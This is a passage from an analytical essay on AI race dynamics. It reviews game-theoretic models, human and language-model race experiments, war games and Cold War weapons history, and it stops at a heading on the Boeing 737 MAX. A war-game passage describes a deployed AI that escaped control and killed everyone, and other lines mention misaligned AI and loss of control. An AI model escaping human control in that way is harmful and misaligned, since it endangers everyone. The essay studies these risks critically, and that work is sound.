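| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing is no longer always better |
| Cooperation makes restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The dangers in the second row include misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could cause at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They lower the reward for racing alone because a slightly better AI may not be enough for domination, rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and a winner that loses control of its AI doesn't dominate anyone. In the last row, they raise the value of mutual restraint because states could share safety research and agree on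 rules while they wait.

The argument about danger does not change the type of game. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (a payoff of 1) than by letting the rival win (0), and this holds unless a mutual race becomes the worse of the two outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be far worse than a rival's domination, which would push the payoff for a mutual race below 0, but they set this possibility aside. They also take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, though they argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

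The outcome therefore depends on whether each player prefers winning alone to a shared pause, and players differ in this. Suppose one of two governments has the stag-hunt payoffs, while the ruler of the other wants to dominate and values racing alone at 10. The ruler races whatever the other government does. The peaceful government knows this and races as well, since 1 is better than 0, and both end up with 1. As Hobbes would have expected, one ambitious ruler is enough to ruin a stag hunt. A peaceful government that only suspects its rival of such ambition will also race if its suspicion is strong enough. With the payoffs in the last row, it should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above one third. The exact fraction means little because the sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary, but every stag hunt has some such threshold.

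The value of 5 for mutual restraint is also open to challenge. It depends on inspections and penalties that work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that estimating the chance of sufficient cooperation is beyond the scope of their paper. Someone who thinks states will cheat can keep the value of mutual restraint at 3 instead of 5, return the reward for racing alone to 4, and get the prisoner's dilemma again.

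### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also found that mutual restraint can be stable, as long as the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises their result and argues that it applies only before a race begins. He thinks that once a race is under way, even an enormous catastrophe will not slow anyone down.

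His argument compares two payoffs. A developer has spent, or must spend, an amount I to deploy an AGI worth V. The AGI is safe with probability p, and otherwise a disaster costs each player D. In the simplest version, the player who comes second gets no share of V:

Deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

The expected cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the developer deploys as soon as pV exceeds I. If p is ½, I is 10 and D, the cost of disaster, is 100, the developer deploys once V passes 20, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of this region to 1,020 but leaves the bottom at 20, so a bigger disaster lowers the expected payoff of deployment without making deployment less likely.

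The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if the developer waits, the rival will certainly deploy an equally unsafe system. Suppose instead that when the developer waits, the rival deploys nine times in ten and otherwise also waits, in which case both get 0. The developer then deploys only if V exceeds 30 when D is 100, or 120 when D is 1,000. Even a 10% chance that the rival will wait therefore makes the size of the disaster relevant to the decision. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence works because a state that waits can expect to survive. He and Abraham and colleagues disagree about whether a developer can still influence its rival, which can't be settled by algebra.

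He also describes a motive that fits none of the three accounts neatly. A developer that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's gains a "saviour premium" from deploying first, equal to D times the difference in safety. If it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, and D is 1,000, the premium is 100, ten times the investment of 10. It would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to stop the rival from deploying a less safe one. The more a developer fears catastrophe, the larger its premium. Two rival developers can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about having the safer AI.

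### Slowing down without an enforcer

In the models described so far, each player makes a single decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant rate g, which is a fraction of full speed. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it hasn't happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until safety research catches up with its existing systems.

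A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Some invented figures make this concrete. Let α be 50% a year and β 30% a year when a firm develops at full speed, and let safety advance at 60% of full speed. If both firms race, the profits of each grow by 20% a year. If both practise pacing, which here means moving exactly along the safety threshold, profits grow by 12%. Racing together therefore buys 8 points of growth a year at the price of some risk. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher interest rate would, so joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

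hazard rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.4 × 20% = 8% a year.

That condition compares two things the firms might do together, but a firm deciding alone faces a different calculation. Suppose it is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If it slows down to the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up 0.4 × 50%, or 20 points of growth a year, and the rival's progress still hurts it. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 20% a year.

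| Hazard rate above the threshold | What can last if both firms start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 8% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 8% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Between the lower cutoff of 8% and the upper one of 20%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they can still get stuck in a race because neither gains by slowing down alone. This is the stag hunt again, with a hazard rate in place of arbitrary payoffs.

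Pacing in the middle range needs no court or government to enforce it. Each firm keeps to the threshold because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. That weakens the geopolitical account's first premise, the lack of any authority above states. If two profit-maximising firms can restrain each other by threatening to race, two governments might manage it too, provided the shared danger is large enough and each can see what the other is doing.

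If the leading firm is already far above the threshold by the time restraint would begin, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example instead of 60%, the two cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10% a year.

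Even a hazard that counts as low in this model can add up to a large risk. At 5% a year, the firms in the example race forever, and the chance of disaster within ten years is about 39%. They race because Fudenberg and Koh assume that they consider only their own lost profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

In the model so far, each firm can see how advanced the other is, but real AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly returns to full speed builds a lead during the delay and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts racing too. With the figures above and a hazard of 10% a year, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 16 months. At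 9%, the limit is only about 8 months. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and holds however long the delay if the hazard is high enough. Firms in the middle range could therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator track and report on their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. Both can be right because they describe different situations. If a competitor has only one chance to act, learning how far behind it is tells it how much safety it must sacrifice to catch up. If firms can respond to each other over time, they need information to detect a rival that abandons restraint. AI development takes years and involves many decisions, so it resembles the second situation more closely, at least until the final stage, when a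 single decision to deploy might determine the outcome. Inspections would probably do more good if they began well before that stage.

### How much of the haste comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to carrying out the removal test. He models three AI companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

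Gan gives two reasons why companies go too fast. The first is competition for commercial leadership, which rewards a company for arriving before the others. The second is an externality, because each company bears only a third of the risk its own speed adds. Both disappear under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three companies to maximise their joint value.

| Reasons for haste that remain | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
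|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing companies get through the whole period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Progress continues even when only 0.06% of a company's computing power goes to research, because that computing power doubles every six months and even this small share eventually becomes large.

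The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The contest's share of this reduction depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction. If he removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

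The order matters so much because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. For a racing company, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of its stake, with 2.5% coming from better odds of winning the commercial prize and 0.25% from getting the money sooner. A company that bore all the hazard it created would accept a month's delay if the delay lowered the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by 0.0275. A company that bears only a third of the hazard would require a reduction three times as large, about 0.083. Under the common rule, nobody gains a lead, so a reduction of just 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay. Neither the contest nor the externality alone produces anything like the full race, much as skipping the tests required both a commercial and a military reason in the invented case of two states.

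Gan describes this as an illustration, and the inputs are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the calculation was almost certain to show a strong contest. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average drops to 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes companies settle on the 50% share.

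The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety research accumulating over time. Without that, a slower company would spend more months exposed to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan counts no danger after the period ends, so 6% is far too low if a superintelligence would remain hard to control for decades.

Gan's externality is also much narrower than the one in the corporate account. It covers only the harm that one company does to the other two and leaves out the deaths of everyone else, which make up nearly all of the loss. His common rule is the one a cartel would choose for the benefit of its owners, who want to survive. His percentages therefore cannot show whether competition matters more than the pursuit of profit under limited liability, because he counts the public's loss as zero in all four rows.

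The policy results are perhaps more useful than the percentages. If one company alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds everyone. Rules about safety effort alone also have a limited effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, he doubts that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would slow the race.

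In his main calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by different reasoning. According to Gan's summary, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Both results suggest that breaking up the large AI companies to prevent a dangerous concentration of power could make the race more dangerous, while a monopoly would remove the race but leave whoever runs it without a rival.

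Surprisingly, Gan finds that complete openness would remove the race as effectively as the common rule. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, each company's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep a good deal secret. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the publications too, and terrorists, who might benefit from them most.

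### Firms or states

The mathematics of these models doesn't depend on whether the players are firms or states, so a proof that racing erodes safety supports the geopolitical and corporate accounts equally well. Armstrong and colleagues write about teams. Tan calls his players sovereign agents but illustrates their motives with statements by company executives. Fudenberg and Koh describe profit-maximising firms and add that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

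Deciding between them would take a model with several firms inside each of several rival states, and none of these researchers provides one. The formula s = d/e is a crude substitute. A leader with several rivals must keep its safety level low enough to stay ahead of each of them, so the rival with the smallest d/e sets the limit. Suppose an American company has a lead of 0.05 over a domestic competitor, with an enmity of 0.5 between them, and a lead of 0.2 over a Chinese developer, with an enmity of 0.8. The formula gives a safety level of 0.1 for the domestic competitor and 0.25 for the Chinese developer, so the American company chooses 0.1.

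In this case, ending the rivalry between the two states would not change safety, while a law that ended competition between the American companies would raise it to 0.25. If the two leads are swapped, so that the Chinese developer is only 0.05 behind, safety falls to about 0.06. The domestic law then has no effect, and ending the rivalry with China raises safety to 0.4. Which account is right therefore depends on who is close behind the leader and how much the leader would mind losing to them, both of which depend on the particular companies and governments involved.

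## What experiments and war games show

Players in race models cut corners because they benefit from it. Real people might be more cautious or more reckless, so researchers have observed volunteers in simulated races. Other studies keep the situation the same and vary the participants.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers online and had each run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Every race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

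Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 extra points per round whatever the rival did. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% chance.

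The first three rows of this table give a player's expected points in a nine-round race, and the last row gives what people did.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe round against a rival who always plays Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Share of Unsafe choices after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |

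When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always play Safe do more than eight times as well as two who always play Unsafe. But a player whose rival always plays Safe can take the whole prize with a single Unsafe round, at a 10% risk of losing it. Each player therefore has a strong reason to get slightly ahead, which gives the other a reason to catch up.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting their data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither hypothesis held. People facing the 90% maximum chose Unsafe as often as people facing 60%, although racing together was worth only a quarter as much to them. Tan predicts that a bigger disaster will not slow racers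 when everyone suffers it. In this experiment, a bigger risk made no visible difference even though only the player who took it could suffer.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Participants in this group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, which suggests that people do respond to risk when it is low enough. However, the groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

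The rival's last move did predict people's choices. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link (p = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the version of the analysis). The preregistered statistical model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the effect is smaller and just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

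If people do copy their rivals, one reckless player can draw a careful one into a race. Copying can also help, because the threat of it sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their planned tests had failed. They report two full versions of the analysis, one of which accounts for each player's first move. In that version, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind chose Unsafe more often (p = 0.048), but the same effect is not significant in the other version (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler version that ignores how position and previous choices combine shows no sign that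 players who are behind take more risks.

Even a solid effect would be hard to interpret. A player too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 extra points per round by playing Unsafe and cannot suffer a setback, so they might choose Unsafe even if they had no fear of losing. In a real race, a company that was behind would have more reason for caution, because an AI catastrophe would hurt it too.

Every participant had a rival, which is a bigger problem for comparing the three accounts. The experiment varied the danger but not the competition, so it cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without a race. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to measuring this. In them, people often took more risks when the winner received a larger share of the rewards or when their own chance of winning was low, although the effect depended on details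 such as gender and whether someone had just won or lost. These results support the idea that competition itself causes some of the risk-taking but, like the race models, they cannot separate the corporate account from the geopolitical one.

### Language models in the same game

Both researchers then joined a larger team that ran the race with AI language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Sonnet 22%, Opus 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

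GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games matched none of them. The other models tended to repeat themselves, and all of Opus's games fell into two patterns. Opus also reacted to risk far more sharply than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

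It would be a mistake to read human motives into these results, because the model was given an instruction about how to act, while people brought their own taste for risk to the experiment. When the researchers told a model that it was running a company whose boss liked risk, instead of one whose boss avoided it, its share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own taste for risk made almost no difference to their play.

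Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed comprehension test on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, when the team replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which action. The study is useful to anyone planning to let AI agents make competitive decisions, but it can't show whether an executive or a president would race for money, out of fear or for glory.

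### Intelligence Rising

War games offer richer situations than a choice between two buttons. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team takes up to two policy actions of its own invention and decides how to spend its AI research capacity, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some of these moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. When a team deploys the game's most advanced kind of AI, roughly AGI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

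*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, think-tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies, and at least 39 games had some players who worked on AI or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk.

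In some of the games, companies raced each other without government involvement. In most, governments competed through their own companies by backing them with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, governments raced each other directly, which often required a government to take over a company first because companies had most of the research capacity. Whatever form the race took, American companies usually ended up aligned with the US government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government.

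The games in which both governments stayed in the background come closest to the removal test. American companies tended to get ahead quickly in those games but often still neglected safety, as the corporate account predicts. The facilitators also found that players usually portrayed companies as less responsible than either government. Even when the governments began in the background, China sometimes responded violently to the American lead, and in quite a few games of all kinds the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. In these simulations, companies contributed more than states to the danger of unsafe AI but less to the danger of war.

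The best results came when China had taken control of its companies and the two states had also reached an agreement. This fits the idea that ending only the rivalry between states, or only the one between firms, may achieve little. But agreements were fragile. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to cheat, and usually at least one did.

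Some teams paused development before reaching AGI, and this often prevented a disaster. But no team that had the most advanced system ready delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew a lot about AI risk, and some worked on reducing it. Since even they did not wait, the pressure of a race may matter more than the values of whoever is in charge. Another explanation is that players who thought real executives were reckless played them that way, knowing that nobody would be hurt.

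The game's rules also made some of these findings more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Companies did race ahead in most games, but given this design, that is weak evidence about real companies. They also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, although real progress later came closer to the game's than they had thought it would. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, relying partly on memory. They had filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of these biases.

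TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game held in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. No team spent anything on safety research in the turn that brought human-level AI within reach. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful system without knowing whether it was safe, and the system escaped control and killed everyone with nanotechnology. According to TIME, the rules reflect the game makers' belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous, and the moderators mainly wanted to convey urgency. Such a game can show how a disaster might unfold, but how often it ends badly is not an estimate of the real probability of disaster.

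The game also provides almost no evidence about the wish to dominate. Each player receives a country or a company with its own conditions for winning, and nobody plays a leader who wants to rule everyone, including his own side. Testing the human-drives account therefore requires different experiments.

### Changing the players

*Negotiating Authoritarianism* (2025) describes an experiment that the psychologist Bob Altemeyer ran at the University of Manitoba in October 1994. Students played the Global Change Game, a simulation in which they controlled the world for forty years. On the first night, all 67 players had scored low on a test of authoritarianism. They disarmed their regions and cooperated, although 400 million people still died of hunger and disease. On the next night, 68 students who had scored high played under the same rules and started a nuclear war that killed 7.4 billion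 people.

The contrast is dramatic, but it comes from only two games. Everyone on a given night shared the same world, and a few hotheads could have started the war for all of them, so the 135 students don't count as 135 separate pieces of evidence. If authoritarianism made no difference and any group had an even chance of starting a nuclear war, then in one pair of games out of four the authoritarians would have a war and the others would not. Relying on the result would require many more pairs.

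Authoritarianism is also the wrong trait for a strict test of the human-drives account. Altemeyer's scale mostly measures how willing people are to submit to established authorities and to attack those whom the authorities condemn. Many high scorers would rather follow a strong leader than be one, and *The Authoritarians* (Altemeyer, 2006) discusses followers and leaders in separate chapters. The social dominance orientation scale measures how much people want some groups to rank above others, which is closer to the drive that Hobbes and Morgenthau had in mind.

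Altemeyer combined the two traits in later simulations, published in 2003 as *What Happens When Authoritarians Inherit the Earth?* Altemeyer again compared two worlds, according to Johnson (2015). This time some of the players scored high on both scales, which let him study what happens when willing followers meet people who want to dominate them. That question suits the human-drives account better, but a comparison of two worlds has the same statistical weakness as before.

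Holding power might also change people who had no special wish for it. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team at Stanford University randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became so cruel that he ended the experiment after six days. Thibault Le Texier later showed from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards, which makes their cruelty much weaker evidence about power. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher got a different result when they ran a mock prison with 15 men for the BBC. In their study, published in 2006, the guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

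Results from smaller manipulations of power have also held up poorly. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive posture for two minutes made people more willing to gamble. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested the effect again in 2015 with 200 people, participants who held the expansive posture said they felt more powerful but took no more risks. Holding a posture is very different from controlling an army or a data centre, so this failure does not show that real power is harmless. But anyone who claims that power corrupts AI leaders should rely on the records of actual leaders rather than on these experiments.

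### Situation and person together

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants without regard to ambition, and the participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time for a prize of £2. A race can evidently produce a lot of risk-taking without anyone who wants to dominate. Participants' taste for risk hardly mattered, but this does not count against the human-drives account, because someone may dislike gambling and still want to rule. Altemeyer's games suggest that personality can matter a great deal, but they included so few worlds that the evidence is weak. On present evidence, the case that competitive situations make people careless is somewhat stronger than the case that dangerous personalities do.

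A better experiment would vary both competition and the desire to dominate. Researchers could sort people by social dominance, then have half the pairs compete for a prize and the other half split it equally regardless of who gets further. If everyone becomes careful when the prize is shared, competition was the main cause of the risk-taking. If people who want to dominate still take risks to finish ahead, removing the competition would not be enough. If only these people are reckless, and only when they can win the prize, the two causes depend on each other, as the market and military pressures did in the hypothetical case of two states.

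The language-model study varied both the game and the character that a model played. For GPT-5.4-nano, the assigned character mattered far more than the model's position in the race. The study shows how to compare the effects of situation and character, but an assigned character is no substitute for a person's own motives.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind could miss one way rivalry and personality interact. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* describes how small societies restrained overbearing leaders through ridicule, disobedience, desertion and sometimes assassination. It also argues that groups tolerate such leaders more when they compete with other groups, because a domineering leader can then be useful. If so, rivalry between states or firms helps to put domineering people in charge. An experiment in which researchers decide who leads could not detect this effect.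 To test for it, researchers would have to let groups choose their own leaders, with some groups facing a rival and others not.

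## What earlier technologies and disasters show

History includes real decisions that took years and put millions of lives at risk, which experiments with volunteers playing for £2 cannot reproduce. Supporters of each account have their favourite cases. But there are only a few, and people remember them because of how they ended, so they are poor evidence of how often rivalry, competition or ambition leads to disaster. The cases involve bombs, aircraft, germs and grain quotas, none of which could pursue aims of their own. They can help explain why people took risks with dangerous technologies, but they include no example of people trying to keep control of a machine that resisted them.

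### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project began with the fear of a German one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. They did, but at about the same time Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept only a modest reactor programme. The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak.

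The Americans behaved as the geopolitical account predicts. They could not see what their rival was doing, so they prepared for the worst and kept doing so as contrary evidence came in. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite doubt remained. Proof came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, recalling how he found documents in Strasbourg that showed Germany had no atomic weapons.

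The project continued, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left that December. He explains in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, that he had joined to stop Hitler from winning the war with a bomb, and that reason no longer applied. He writes that others with similar qualms stayed, most often because they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

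Conscience was probably not the only reason Rotblat left. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists, and it suited them to remove everyone from their team who was not British. Rotblat had also stayed for about nine months after hearing Groves say, in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. His departure is therefore weak evidence about the power of conscience, but the project did continue after the German threat disappeared.

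Defenders of the geopolitical account can answer that other rivals took Germany's place. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. This answer is fair, but the account is hard to refute if its defenders can replace one rival with another whenever they need to. Curiosity and careers kept the scientists working, which fits a broad version of the human-drives account but not the usual version about domination. Profit mattered very little. DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar.

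### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, and the American government had to decide whether to respond by building a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, yet no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build it. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

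The six also addressed the argument that the Soviets might build a Super. They thought American work on it would not deter the Soviets, and that the United States could survive coming second because, if the Soviets ever used one, it could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy (1,000^⅔ = 100). By later counts, the United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949. Together they could have devastated about as much ground as eight of the smallest Supers, or fewer than two of the largest. So a Soviet arsenal of Supers would soon have been much more destructive than the American stockpile. But deterrence doesn't require equal destruction, and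 retaliation with 170 atomic bombs would have done terrible damage to any attacker.

President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

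Herbert York, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and would have gone ahead in either case. But the committee's majority had not relied on Soviet restraint. In the terms of the race models, Truman thought that holding back alone was the worst outcome, while the committee thought it was tolerable.

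Both sides of this dispute faced the same Soviet Union under the same anarchy but reached opposite conclusions. Anarchy alone therefore cannot explain the decision, which also depended on how bad people believed it would be to come second. Curiosity also played a part. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project. He told a hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it.

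### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts American intelligence agencies had made the year before.

| Forecast by | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
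| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

According to a memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the US State Department, estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month, US intelligence agencies settled on 10 to 25. The Soviet Union probably had four, while the United States had about forty. The CIA (1975) called the dispute an information gap, which spies, intercepted signals and photographs had closed by the end of 1961.

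Uncertainty about a rival again led people to assume the worst, some more than others. The Air Force, which would receive the money for new American ICBMs, forecast four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did. This looks rather like competition between firms, with armed services competing for budgets instead of customers. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, made a forecast much closer to the Air Force's.

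John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). His administration learned within a year of taking office that the gap did not exist, but it still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead may therefore have contributed to the Soviet build-up.

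Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) treats the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as sprints based on a mistake, and warns that a race to AGI could be another. Belfield offers the two cases as cautionary tales and doesn't claim that most races are imaginary. He also thinks it was defensible to start the atomic bomb project while nobody knew what Germany was doing. He sensibly advises finding out whether a race exists before joining it, but in both of his cases the programme continued after the truth came out, because by then other people wanted it for other reasons. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which better information makes restraint easier, assumes that competitors will adjust their speed when they learn something new, which large programmes evidently do slowly.

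### The Boeing 737 MAX

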